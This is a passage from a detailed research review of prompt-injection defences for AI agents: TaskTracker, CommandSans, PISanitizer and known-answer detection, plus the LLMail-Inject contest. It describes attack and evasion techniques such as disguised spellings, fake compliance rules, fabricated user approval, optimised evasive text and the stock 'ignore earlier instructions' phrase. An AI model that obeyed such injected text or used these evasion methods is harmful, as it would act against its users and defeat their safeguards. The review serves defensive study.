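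Abdelnabi and colleagues also trained a small network to map each set of activations to a point, so that the point barely moves when the model reads clean text but moves far when it reads an injected task. The distance it moves is the anomaly score. This detector was slightly less accurate than the linear probe, but they used it for many of their experiments on what the activations capture.

Neither version changes the language model or needs it to generate text. The main extra computation is running the model on the template. On one model, Mistral 7B, probes that read a single layer worked as well without the template as with it, so a developer might be able to reuse activations that the model already computes.

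### Harmless tasks in place of attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues make each training example by pairing a request with a Wikipedia paragraph from the SQuAD dataset. The request is a question about the paragraph or a general task, such as translating it or extracting keywords. For a positive example, they insert a second task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. For instance, they might insert a question about the capital of France into a paragraph about a medieval battle.

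The inserted text consists of a trigger, which draws attention to the instruction that follows, and a payload, which states the task. GPT-4 wrote the triggers, which range from subtle hints to alerts in capital letters. The payloads are trivia questions, language exercises and everyday instructions from a public dataset.

There is reason to expect a probe trained on trivia to catch data theft, because an instruction's content doesn't determine whether it is an injection. An assistant that answers a trivia question hidden in a web page makes the same mistake as one that obeys a hidden order to forward a password, because both treat data as a command. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare separating data from commands to the computer security rule that a region of memory may hold data or executable code, but never both. A jailbreak detector can't rely on this separation, because users are entitled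 to give instructions and only some of those instructions are harmful.

In terms of the game described earlier, TaskTracker assumes that the attack region lies inside a larger region B, which contains the outside texts that make a model register a task its user didn't set. This covers any injection that works by giving the model an order, but it may not cover a page that plants a false fact for the assistant to repeat. The guarantee also depends on how much ordinary text falls in B, and ordinary emails often contain requests. CommandSans makes a similar assumption, but about the words in the text rather than the model's reaction to them.

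### Static tests

The test set contained types of payload the probe had never seen, including harmful questions, coding tasks and ready-made jailbreaks. Abdelnabi and colleagues modelled the test triggers on human-written injections. They also included some passages much longer than those in training, to check that the probe wasn't just reacting to length.

At the best layer tested, the linear probe's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999 on each of six language models. At the first layer it was only 0.62 to 0.83, so most of the signal appears as the model processes the text. Trained on 5% of the training set, about 40,000 examples, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.9986.

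A high score could have come from a shortcut, such as detecting an abrupt change of topic. To check this, the researchers ran a test in which the user's request and the injected task were different questions about the same paragraph. AUROC on a small Phi-3 model was 0.98 or higher at every layer tested. However, the paper reports the same five figures for a separate test on translation tasks, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

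A more informative related test used clean passages that contained the same questions as the attacks, but in ordinary prose, such as "you may be wondering" followed by the question and its answer. In the attacks, the same question was an instruction to the model. Early layers barely separated the two, with AUROCs of 0.618 and 0.577, but the three later layers tested all reached at least 0.989. This suggests that the later layers distinguish between a question the text mentions and one addressed to the model.

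Abdelnabi and colleagues then compared TaskTracker with two text classifiers trained on attacks, Meta's open Prompt Guard and Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields. Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields as trained on known injection techniques in several languages and continually updated. The second test set was an internal collection of about 13,000 examples that included very long documents, several languages, code, encoded text and synthetic emails.

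| Detector | AUROC on the paper's own test set | AUROC on the internal collection |
|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar attacks | not reported | 0.989 |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

TaskTracker scored highest on the test set its developers had built, which shares the structure of its training data, but scored below Prompt Shields on the internal collection. Prompt Shields had an advantage there because it had been trained on similar data. When TaskTracker was also trained on similar data, it scored highest again. Activations therefore seem useful for detecting injections with or without attack examples in the training data, but training on harmless tasks didn't fully prepare the probe for realistic injections. A detector with an AUROC of 0.934 can also miss many attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

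### What the probe responds to

Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that activation differences show which instructions a model is likely to carry out. They tested this by asking the Mixtral model to summarise 1,000 real chatbot conversations from WildChat, which are harmless but full of instructions. They varied only how firmly the prompt told the model to ignore those instructions.

| Text the model read | Average distance moved |
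|---|---|
| Clean passages | 0.55 |
| Conversations, identified only as conversations | 1.15 |
| Conversations, with a delimiter and an order to follow no further instructions | 1.03 |
| Conversations, with the strongest order to ignore instructions | 0.54 |
| Passages with an injected task | 1.57 |

The same kind of text looked suspicious or harmless depending on what the model had been told to do with it. This supports the researchers' view, because a classifier that reads only the conversations would have given them the same score whatever the model had been told. It also shows that false alarms will come from harmless conversations when the model has no firm warning, since these scored closer to attacks than to clean passages.

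They also found that the distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. The probe therefore seems to detect that the model has noticed an instruction and not dismissed it, rather than that the model will follow it. This mostly helps defenders, because the probe also catches attempts that would have failed. But it weakens the argument that an attack can't work without setting off the probe. The model often notices an instruction without following it, and the data don't rule out that it could follow one without the kind of noticing the probe learned to detect.

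The paper includes two small adaptive tests. In one, the injected text presented its task as a step in the user's own task, and in the other it asked the model to lie about having received new instructions. Neither change helped the attacker. On Llama-3 8B, the average distances were 1.18 and 1.40, compared with 1.30 for ordinary injections and 0.20 for clean text. Both attacks were written by hand rather than found by a search against the probe, so they are weak evidence about a determined attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues presented them only as a start, and announced a public contest to test the detector properly.

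### The LLMail-Inject contest

The contest, LLMail-Inject, simulated an email assistant. Participants played an attacker who could send one of the emails in a user's inbox. The user would make an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary of recent messages about a project. The attacker won if the assistant then called a tool to send a particular email that the user had not asked for. In the harder scenarios, the attacker also had to get the assistant to retrieve the attacker's email, or had to steal information from the inbox.

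Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) set out the defences before the contest began:

- Prompt Shields examined the text.
- TaskTracker examined activations.
- An LLM judge, a language model prompted to look for attacks, gave its own verdict.
- Spotlighting marked the outside text so that the assistant could distinguish it from the user's instructions. It is a preventive measure and detects nothing.
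- A final option combined all of these, and a single email had to get past every one.

Two language models, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, and four scenarios brought the total to 40 combinations to beat. Teams of one to five members could submit emails through a website or with a program, according to Microsoft's official contest page. Prizes totalled $10,000. Teams earned bonus points for being early and for beating combinations that few others had beaten, which gave them a reason to work on the hard ones.

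In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 participants made 370,724 submissions, or about 600 each, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). A second phase began in March 2025 with two of the same scenarios and stronger defences. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the paper on the results, reports 839 participants and 461,640 submissions over both phases, so about 91,000 submissions came in the second.

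Participants knew how every defence worked, and after each submission they learned which stages the email had passed, such as retrieval and detection, but not the detector scores. They also couldn't read the assistant's replies. The overall winner complained about this, remarking that in reality "an attacker would test on their own accounts first". However, the TaskTracker toolkit is public and covers Phi-3-medium, so a team with enough computing power could have practised offline on a very similar detector.

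| Defence | Team success rate at level 4 | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 0.60 | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 0.44 | 159 |
| LLM judge | 0.32 | 506 |

In Level 4, the last of the four scenarios, TaskTracker did better than Prompt Shields, even though Prompt Shields was trained on real attacks and TaskTracker on benign text such as trivia questions. This is the best evidence so far that training without attacks doesn't have to make a detector easier to defeat. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, though, because Prompt Shields reads text and TaskTracker reads activations. The LLM judge did better than both, and its builders had only written a prompt for it.

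Attackers beat all three defences. Nearly half the teams counted at level 4 got an attack past TaskTracker. If attempts were independent, 159 failures before a success would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt against TaskTracker, compared with 1.1% against Prompt Shields and 0.2% against the judge. But participants learned as they went, so a typical team's chances were probably lower than this at the start and much higher by the end. These figures also leave out teams that never succeeded, so they describe the more capable or luckier teams.

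Needing 159 attempts would hinder an attacker who had to make them all on the victim, because sending one person 159 suspicious emails would probably get the sender blocked. But if attackers can open an account with the same assistant and practise there, as the winner suggested, they can send the victim only the email that works.

The success rates also don't account for false alarms. A detector that flagged half of all ordinary email would be very hard to beat in a contest like this one, but it would be useless in practice. It is difficult to compare an LLM judge with the other detectors at the same false alarm rate, because it usually answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust.

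### Live attacks and replayed ones

The contest also produced a very large collection of attacks that researchers can run on any new detector. Replaying them is easy and repeatable, and they are more varied than most researchers could write themselves. For a detector built after the contest, however, this is a static test rather than an adaptive one, because the people who wrote the emails were adapting to the defence they faced at the time.

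*LLMail-Inject* reports recalls between 0.88 and 0.998 for later versions of TaskTracker, which read the activations of newer language models. Two of these versions had recalls of 0.881 and 0.949 on attacks from the first phase. Nobody in that phase could have designed an email against them, so the figures show only that the method transfers to attacks aimed at an older detector. Many of the emails had been written to get past defences that included the original TaskTracker, and a new probe on a different model still caught most of them.

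The newer versions' recalls of 88% and 95% don't measure how often an attacker would fail. If these recalls applied to all 370,724 submissions in the first phase, the two detectors would have missed about 44,000 and 19,000 emails. Many of those would not have worked on the assistant, and some weren't attacks at all, which makes the recalls lower than they should be. But an attacker needs only one email that gets past the detector and works on the assistant, and can develop it from the ones the detector missed.

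In the second phase, the newer versions of TaskTracker were among the defences that participants faced live, so recalls on those submissions, which account for the top of the range, don't measure transfer alone. They also don't measure worst-case robustness, because recall over all submissions gives a clumsy first attempt the same weight as the polished email that finally gets through, and a few persistent teams can supply a large share of the submissions. Even a recall of 0.998 would miss about 180 of 91,000 submissions.

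Detectors can do much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones, as a recent test of assistants that browse the web shows. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested SnapGuard, which looks for injections in screenshots. With fixed attack pages, no attempt to make an assistant that saw only screenshots log in or grant permission on a malicious page succeeded. After up to ten rounds of revising the pages using the detector's feedback, 75% of attempts succeeded. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested injection detectors on fixed attacks and therefore calls its detection rates upper bounds.

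Participants in LLMail-Inject worked largely by trial and error with yes-or-no feedback, so the contest doesn't set an upper limit on what an attacker can do to TaskTracker. Rahman and Alouani (2026), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections*, optimised text directly against task-drift probes. The text evaded all the probes at once in up to 94% of cases on one model and 99.6% on another. Those rates count only evasion, so they can't be compared with the contest's, where the assistant also had to carry out the attack. Rahman and Alouani report that retraining the probes on such attacks was highly effective. However, the retrained detector is no longer trained only on benign data, and an attacker could try again against it.

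### Evasive emails worked less often

The contest data record whether the assistant called the tool even when a defence had detected the email. Researchers can therefore test whether evading detection makes an attack less effective.

| Submissions | Number | Assistant called the tool | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 183,000 | 34,000 | 18.6% |
| Not detected | 180,000 | 7,200 | 4.0% |

Emails that escaped detection were less than a quarter as likely to make the assistant call the tool as emails that were detected. This gap matters for anyone who estimates joint success by multiplying two averages, as Zhang and colleagues did for MTK. Here, about 11.3% of all submissions triggered the tool and 49.6% escaped detection. Multiplying these rates gives 5.6%, but only 2.0% of submissions did both.

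Part of the gap exists because some submissions weren't attacks, and an email that contains no request will neither alert a detector nor trigger a tool. But for this to explain the whole gap, more than three quarters of the undetected emails would have to be harmless, even if every detected one was a real attack, and that seems unlikely. Weak attacks probably explain more of the gap, since both the detector and the assistant can easily miss a weak instruction.

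There is also direct evidence that the same wording affects both whether a model obeys an injection and how far its activations move. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite earlier research in which models followed injected instructions more often when the wording was more insistent. In their own tests on Llama-3 8B, injections with a trigger moved the activations by 1.30 on average, compared with 0.67 for injections without one and 0.20 for clean text. One of the contest's prizewinners had a similar problem with the LLM judge, which would detect a style of email that worked well on the assistant, so the participant had to look for another.

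So the trade-off is probably real for the average email, but attackers who know the defence search for exceptions, and 7,200 submissions triggered the tool without being detected. Far fewer succeeded at every stage, but the 0.814% that did in the first phase still come to about 3,000 emails.

### Stacked defences

If evading one detector makes an attack less effective, evading several at once should weaken it further, and should also be harder if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of attacks. Only 0.1% of attacks get past all three if their mistakes are independent, but 10% do if they all miss the same attacks. Prompt Shields, TaskTracker and an LLM judge examine different things, so their mistakes may be closer to independent. But independence on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against someone who deliberately looks for emails that all three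 miss.

The contest's results show that skilled people could find attacks that beat the combined defence. Eight of the 40 combinations used this defence, one for each pairing of scenario and model. The top two teams each beat 36 of the 40. Even if a team's four failures were all against the combined defence, it must have beaten that defence in the other four combinations. The next two teams each beat 35, so each must have beaten the combined defence at least three times.

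Stacking detectors also increases false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of ordinary email could together flag as much as 3%, so a builder who wants to keep the total at 1% might have to limit each one to about a third of a percent. Each detector then catches fewer attacks than it would alone. The combination can still catch more attacks than a single detector, but a fair comparison has to let the single detector flag the full 1%.

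For the second phase, Microsoft added a blocklist to stop earlier successful emails and paraphrases of them, cleaned up the incoming text, rewrote the judge's prompt, installed a newer version of Prompt Shields, moved TaskTracker to newer language models and changed the instructions to the assistant. The share of submissions that succeeded completely fell by more than half. TaskTracker's contribution to this fall is unknown because Microsoft made all these changes at once, and the two phases also differed in their scenarios and participants. The blocklist alone might explain much of the fall if many participants began by resending emails that had worked before.

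Microsoft lists Prompt Shields among its detection tools and TaskTracker under research. It treats detection as one of several layers of defense. It says detecting injections with certainty is still an open research problem, and that its products don't rely on blocking every one. Instead, it limits what a successful injection can do, for example by restricting which data the assistant can read, blocking known ways of sending data out, and requiring the user to approve an email before the assistant sends it.

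## Finding prompt injections by tagging instructions

TaskTracker classifies a whole document at once, so an agent that acts on its warnings has to discard the document or stop the task. TaskTracker also needs the model's activations, which the makers of most commercial models don't share. CommandSans needs only the text. It deletes the words that instruct an AI and lets the agent continue with the rest.

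A tool output is whatever an agent gets back from a tool, such as an email, a web page or the result of a database search. Before the agent sees it, CommandSans uses a small language model to label each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not, then removes the tokens labelled as instructions. It leaves instructions to people in place. For example, if an email tells a customer to post an application form and also tells the customer's AI assistant to forward bank statements, CommandSans should remove only the second request.

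Das and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model to tag instructions, XLM-RoBERTa-base (279 million parameters), because it can label text but can't follow instructions. When they used GPT-4 instead, it followed instructions in an email to leave certain passages unlabelled.

A false positive also does less harm than in a detector that blocks whole documents, because the agent loses only some words. One document-blocking detector stopped every attack in a test on GPT-4o, but with it the agent could complete only 7% of its ordinary tasks.

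### How benign the training data is

CommandSans was trained on 4,000 samples. Half came from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of how well models use software tools, and half from OpenOrca, an open collection of instructions and answers. GPT-4 marked the text in each sample that gave instructions to an AI. Das and colleagues checked 100 samples from each labelling run and found that GPT-4 had mislabelled fewer than 5% on average.

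The researchers describe these samples as entirely non-malicious, but the annotated training sample in the paper is an email with an obvious injection that orders the reader to forward bank statements. Neither BFCL nor OpenOrca is a collection of attacked emails. The sample may belong to the extra data for a second version of the tagger, or they may have written it as an illustration. Someone would have to search the 4,000 samples to find out.

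One of the two worked examples in GPT-4's labeling prompt also contains an injection, which closely resembles the attack that Das and colleagues later used to test CommandSans on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents. This probably had little effect, since the example influenced only the labels, and GPT-4 would have labeled ordinary instructions much the same way without it.

Attacks had more influence on the choice of training data and model. During development, the researchers collected tool outputs, including attacks, from AgentDojo and another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, and checked how well each candidate tagger labelled them. In one of the 14 combinations of data and model they report, they added 3,000 samples from Alpaca, another open instruction dataset, to BFCL and OpenOrca. The share of instruction tokens that the tagger found in AgentDojo outputs fell from 60% to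 25%. Without attacks to test on, a builder would have had trouble noticing that this harmless-looking addition made the tagger so much worse.

So CommandSans may have learned only from benign text, but attack examples probably helped its builders decide which benign text to use. This makes its results on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench less independent than those on other benchmarks.

### Looking for instructions or for malice

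To test whether it is better to look for instructions or for malicious injections, Das and colleagues trained a comparison tagger on about 5,000 artificial tool outputs. They inserted prompts from a collection of direct prompt injections into these outputs and trained the tagger to mark every token of the malicious prompts. They also trained a second version of CommandSans, CommandSans*, on the 4,000 original samples plus 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing attacks, in which GPT-4 had marked only the instructions to an AI.

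The table gives attack success rates on four benchmarks. AgentDojo covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat. InjecAgent's attacks begin with a stock phrase that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. BIPIA hides varied instructions in realistic emails, tables, news articles and code, usually without such phrases. SEP hides harmless questions in data, and an attack succeeds if the model answers the question.

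| Benchmark and model | No defence | Rival trained to find injections | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.67% | 21.92% | 5.80% | 3.48% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4 | 46.4% | 14.2% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| BIPIA, GPT-4o | 57.1% | 56.5% | 13.8% | 26.5% |
| SEP, GPT-4o | 68.25% | 65.12% | 8.77% | 5.65% |

The tagger trained to find malicious text did well only on InjecAgent, where the attacks are obvious and it let through half as many as CommandSans did. It was almost useless on BIPIA and SEP. The SEP result is hardly a failure, since a tagger trained this way has no reason to remove a harmless question. But real injections can be worded just as politely, and a tagger that looks for any instruction doesn't have to judge whether it is malicious.

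The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two taggers were also trained on different texts. They may have differed in size as well, since the paper describes CommandSans as using the base version of XLM-RoBERTa but lists the large version in its table of configurations.

A better-controlled comparison in that table is between two taggers of the same size, trained on almost the same artificial tool outputs. One learned from labels for malicious prompts and the other from labels for instructions to an AI. On AgentDojo outputs that contained instructions, the malicious-prompt tagger flagged 52% and the instruction tagger flagged 93%. On Agent Security Bench, both flagged nearly all the outputs that contained instructions, but the instruction tagger also flagged about 70% of the clean outputs, while the malicious-prompt tagger flagged none of them. A base-size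 tagger trained only on BFCL and OpenOrca also flagged no clean outputs on Agent Security Bench, and it still caught 97.5% of the outputs that contained instructions.

The instruction labels therefore account for much of the improvement on AgentDojo, and the tagger seems to have learned from the benign texts what not to tag. However, these tests measured accuracy against GPT-4's instruction labels, which favours a tagger trained on the same kind of label.

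Adding attack data helped on three of the four benchmarks, but attack success nearly doubled on BIPIA. Most of the increase came from questions about tables, where attack success rose from 11% to 45%. CommandSans* was trained on thousands of attacks placed in the fields of artificial tool outputs, so it may have learned to associate instructions with that setting. A difference in model size, if there was one, could also explain part of the increase.

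Neither version did much to reduce attacks on BIPIA's questions about code, which succeeded 35% of the time with CommandSans and 35.5% without it. Das and colleagues found that in these cases the tagger had correctly removed the instructions but left the accompanying malicious code.

In AgentDojo's travel tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often with CommandSans (22.1%) than without any defence (11.4%). Perhaps the tagger removed the parts of the message that helped GPT-4o recognise the attack, but left enough of the request for the model to follow.

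### The red-team test

These attacks were all fixed in advance, but Das and colleagues also asked experts to attack a simple email agent protected by CommandSans. The attackers had the source code and a full description of the agent, but not the tagger's weights. After each attempt, they saw what the agent had done and which words CommandSans had removed, and they could switch the defence off to practise. Each attempt was a single email. The user then asked for a summary of certain messages, and the attacker won if the agent sent either of two emails that the user hadn't requested.

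About 360 submissions succeeded 2.82% of the time against CommandSans, compared with 34.37% without the defence. The reported percentages all fit a total of 355, which would mean that ten submissions beat CommandSans and 122 worked on the unprotected agent. About two-thirds of the submissions therefore failed even without a defence. If the 122 include the ten that beat CommandSans, it stopped about 92% of the attacks that worked on the unprotected agent.

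This is a good result for a tagger trained on benign text, especially since the attackers got more detailed feedback than participants in LLMail-Inject. But the average participant in that contest made more submissions than all these attackers combined. The paper also reports no automated search for wording that the tagger would miss, although an attacker could run one on a copy of the tagger they built themselves.

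Das and colleagues found two kinds of successful attack. One disguised the spelling of important words, which the agent could still interpret but the tagger couldn't. CommandSans*, which they trained afterwards on randomly altered text as well as attacks, reportedly stopped every attack of this kind. They report only one success for the other kind, so only one email should have beaten CommandSans*, but the reported attack success rate of 1.69% corresponds to six. The paper doesn't explain the other five. Nobody had designed these emails to beat CommandSans*, so the lower success rate against it comes from a static test.

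The second kind of attack used an email that presented the attacker's request as a set of compliance rules. Das and colleagues treat this email as an injection without explicit instructions. Because it was the only success, they infer that such attacks are hard. But the email openly addresses the agent and tells it to complete a task, so CommandSans should have caught it under its own definition, and missing it was a tagging error. The study doesn't show how well an attack without instructions would have done.

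### Finding instructions by following them

A sanitiser can also look for instructions without any tagger training. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use the attention weights of an ordinary language model, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Their method has three steps:

1. An open model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the document along with an order to do anything the document tells it to do. It then generates a single token.
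2. PISanitizer gives each token k in the document a score based on how much attention it received. Every layer of the model computes several sets of attention weights, so PISanitizer averages them within each layer and takes the highest layer.
3. It smooths the scores, joins neighbouring peaks into groups, and finds the group containing the highest-scoring token. If that score exceeds a threshold, it deletes the group.

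In symbols, with a(k, l, h) for the weight that token k receives in set h of layer l,

score of token k = max over l of [ average over h of a(k, l, h) ]

PISanitizer repeats the process up to five times, in case the document contains several injections. The open model never acts on the document's contents, so it can safely follow a malicious instruction for one token. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because wording that makes an injection more compelling also draws more attention to it.

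PISanitizer was tested against six adaptive attacks on 100 question-answering tasks. The attacker knew the method and had the model's weights, and two of the attacks used a 500-step automated search. The attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time without PISanitizer and 0% to 4% of the time with it.

The automated attacks may have been weaker than they look. They were designed to lower the average score of the injected instruction's tokens, but PISanitizer deletes a group based on its highest score. A search could reduce the average considerably and still leave one token with a score high enough to get its group deleted. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in failed attacks on image defences. An attack designed to lower the highest score would test the dilemma better.

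### Manipulation without instructions

CommandSans and PISanitizer both assume that an injection contains an instruction. Geng and colleagues give a counterexample. A user asks which software package to use for a task, and the assistant recommends a malicious one because an attacker has planted a page stating that it is the best. The page contains no instruction, so even a perfect instruction detector would leave it untouched. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that PISanitizer can't stop such an attack and that it would be hard for any defence to stop without extra information.

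Such attacks lie outside the region that the builder guessed, so the guaranteed detection rate is zero. How much this matters depends on the user's request. A false statement can easily corrupt an answer, but it is harder to see how it could make an agent send an email when the user wanted only a summary. The red-team test of CommandSans used a request of that kind, which favoured the defence.

CommandSans doesn't seem to have been tested independently, but similar filters have. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that has no access to the agent's internals or information about which defence it uses. Its only feedback is how often each injection works. A language model uses that feedback to write a new version, six times for each target. Of the ten defences tested, the most similar to CommandSans is DataFilter, a model trained to rewrite text without the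 injected instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success against DataFilter rose from 12.6% with the fixed attack to 33.4% with the adaptive one. Against PIGuard, a classifier, it rose from zero to 28.0%.

Ma and colleagues also sorted tasks by how much the user left to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request. Others name the action but leave a detail to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open requests leave the choice of action to the content, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. In that last group, the adaptive attacks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against DataFilter, PIGuard and a third filter. The rate against PIGuard was 17.3% when the user specified everything.

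An attacker can inject an instruction into a to-do list by adding another item. CommandSans might be especially vulnerable to this because it keeps instructions addressed to people, and the attacker's item can look exactly like one the list's owner wrote for themselves. Nobody has tested CommandSans against this attack, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Instructions that the user wants followed

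A sanitiser can also make the opposite error and remove an instruction the agent needs. Geng and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. The agent completed 82% of tasks without PISanitizer and 71% with it. They found that 11 of the 13 tasks it affected contained legitimate instructions, such as a bill asking for payment to a particular bank account. PISanitizer can't distinguish a real bill from a fraudulent one, so it can remove the account details the agent needs to pay a real bill.

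The trade was clearly worthwhile when the agent was under attack, because attack success fell from 48% to 3% and the agent completed 67% of its tasks instead of 40%. But most documents an agent reads contain no attack, so users would mainly notice the loss.

CommandSans should do better on bills, because their instructions are addressed to people rather than AI. Das and colleagues call removing all AI-directed instructions an "over-approximation" and report that it doesn't harm the agent's usefulness. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 74% of AgentDojo tasks with CommandSans and 69% without it. Deleting text is unlikely to make an agent better at harmless tasks, so the five-point gain is probably chance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, completion fell from 79% to 68% when CommandSans was used. This drop of 11 tasks out of 97 may also be chance, but it is as large as the loss Geng and colleagues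 found.

AgentDojo may also understate how much legitimate activity this approach blocks. In *AgentDyn*, Li and Wen (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for containing no helpful third-party instructions. They wrote 60 open-ended tasks that include such instructions and tested ten defences. Almost all the defences were either insecure or blocked too much legitimate activity.

People increasingly want agents to take orders from others. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe 300 simulated conversations in which a user authorises someone else to make certain requests of the agent. With no filter, three recent models carried out more than 91% of the permitted requests. They also carried out 30% to 36% of the requests that went beyond the permission, which fell to 7% to 25% when the models had seen examples of permitted requests. A filter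 that removed every instruction to an AI would block permitted and unpermitted requests alike, so the user would have to approve each request or exempt that person's messages from filtering.

### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi also led the work on TaskTracker, which relies on separating instructions from data. She and Bagdasarian now argue that this separation can't solve prompt injection for agents that act on their own. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say the head of department has approved it. Recognising the email as a request doesn't help the agent decide whether the approval is real.

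Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and under what conditions people may pass it on. In the researchers' account, an injection works by giving the agent a false belief about one of these things, such as who made a request or whether the user agreed to it.

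To test existing detectors, they wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, about as good as guessing. CommandSans might be better at detecting the false claims, because its labelling rules cover statements intended to make an assistant act. But it might well remove the harmless clause too, so it could still fail to distinguish the two emails in a pair.

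They also ran an adaptive attack on an email assistant with no separate detector. The user had asked it only to read or summarise messages. The attacker, a language model, knew the assistant's system prompt and had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails, usually by fabricating evidence of the user's approval. The assistant's instructions made the attack easier because they told it to send an email whenever that seemed appropriate and not to ask the user first.

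The theoretical part of the argument compares two situations. In one, an action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has made everything the agent can observe look exactly the same, but the action is harmful. Whatever policy the agent follows, it must act with the same probability p in both, so

chance of acting in the attack + chance of refusing the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. This is the total variation ceiling when the distance between attacks and normal inputs is zero.

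Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish that such pairs exist in every system. The problem goes away if the agent uses a check that gives different answers in the two situations, such as asking the user, looking up the approval in company records or requiring a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an assistant with broad powers and little supervision, but much less so for one that can send money only to accounts the user has already approved.

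Restricting actions in this way removes the need to recognise the injection. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, three defences that limit what an agent may do kept attack success at or below 11% for every type of request, including the most open ones. One of them, DRIFT, lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points. The other two, Progent and ROPE, lowered the completion rate by at most 7 points on any model tested.

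## Testing for prompt injection with a known-answer task

Unlike CommandSans, which labels the words of a text to find instructions, known-answer detection checks whether the text disrupts a simple task. It tells a separate detection model to repeat a secret string and ignore whatever follows, then gives it the suspect text. If the reply doesn't contain the secret, the model has probably followed the text instead, so the detector flags it. Yohei Nakajima suggested the idea in a social media post in 2022. The method needs no examples of attacks or benign text, because any model that follows instructions can do the task.

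Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, give a harmless example in which the secret is "DGDSGNH". The first text is a sentence from a film review about two misfits, and the detecting model replies "DGDSGNH", so the text passes. The second text adds a request to say whether another review is positive or negative. The model replies "negative" and leaves out the secret, so the detector flags the text. In symbols, with g for the detecting model, s_d for the instruction to repeat the secret k, and ‖ for joining two texts,

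flag x if k does not appear in g( s_d ‖ x )

The rule gives only a yes or a no, so a builder who wants fewer false alarms can't adjust a threshold. The secret is easy to protect, since the builder can replace it at any time and seven random capital letters allow about eight billion combinations. But an attacker doesn't have to guess it, because any text that still lets the detecting model complete its task will pass.

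### The best detector of 2023

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compares known-answer detection with four other detectors. It uses each of seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, as both the user's task and the attacker's. The table gives the range of results across the seven user tasks for the strongest of five fixed attacks.

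| Detector | Attacks missed | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 77–100% | 0–3% |
| Perplexity of each passage | 40–99% | 0–4% |
| Asking GPT-4 whether to let the text through | 0% | 15–93% |
| Checking that the reply suits the user's task | 15–100% | 0–13% |
| Known-answer detection with GPT-4 | 0–12% | 0–7% |

Known-answer detection clearly had the best combination of few missed attacks and few false alarms, and all its false alarms came from the hate-speech detection task. It did much worse on some of the simpler attacks. When the user wanted grammar corrected and the attacker wanted a text's sentiment classified, it missed 53% of the instances of one simpler attack, 76% of another and 86% of a third, though it caught every instance of a fourth.

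In the 86% case, the attacks that the detector missed made GPT-4 do the attacker's task with 88% accuracy. GPT-4 was both the detector and the target model in this test, so the same model ignored the injection when told to repeat a secret but followed it when told to correct grammar. The strongest attack was easier to catch because it usually overrode both instructions.

The 2023 ranking is out of date. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested known-answer detection on a collection that included newer kinds of attack, and the method missed all of them.

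### Making the detecting model easier to hijack

Resisting injections is a virtue in an assistant, but it makes a model worse at known-answer detection. DataSentinel therefore fine-tunes the detecting model to be more easily hijacked. It also simulates an attacker who tries to evade the detector during training. The two sides have opposing aims, which Liu and colleagues combine in one minimax objective:

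min over g of { average over t, e of max over x_c of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_c)) − α·ℓ(y_e, f(s_t ‖ x_c)) ] + β · average over t of ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x_t)) }

- f is the working model, which does the user's task. As before, g is the detecting model, s_d its instruction and k the secret.
- t is a user's task, with instruction s_t and clean data x_t.
- e is an attacker's task, and y_e is the answer the attacker wants from f.
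- x_c is the data after the attacker has contaminated it.
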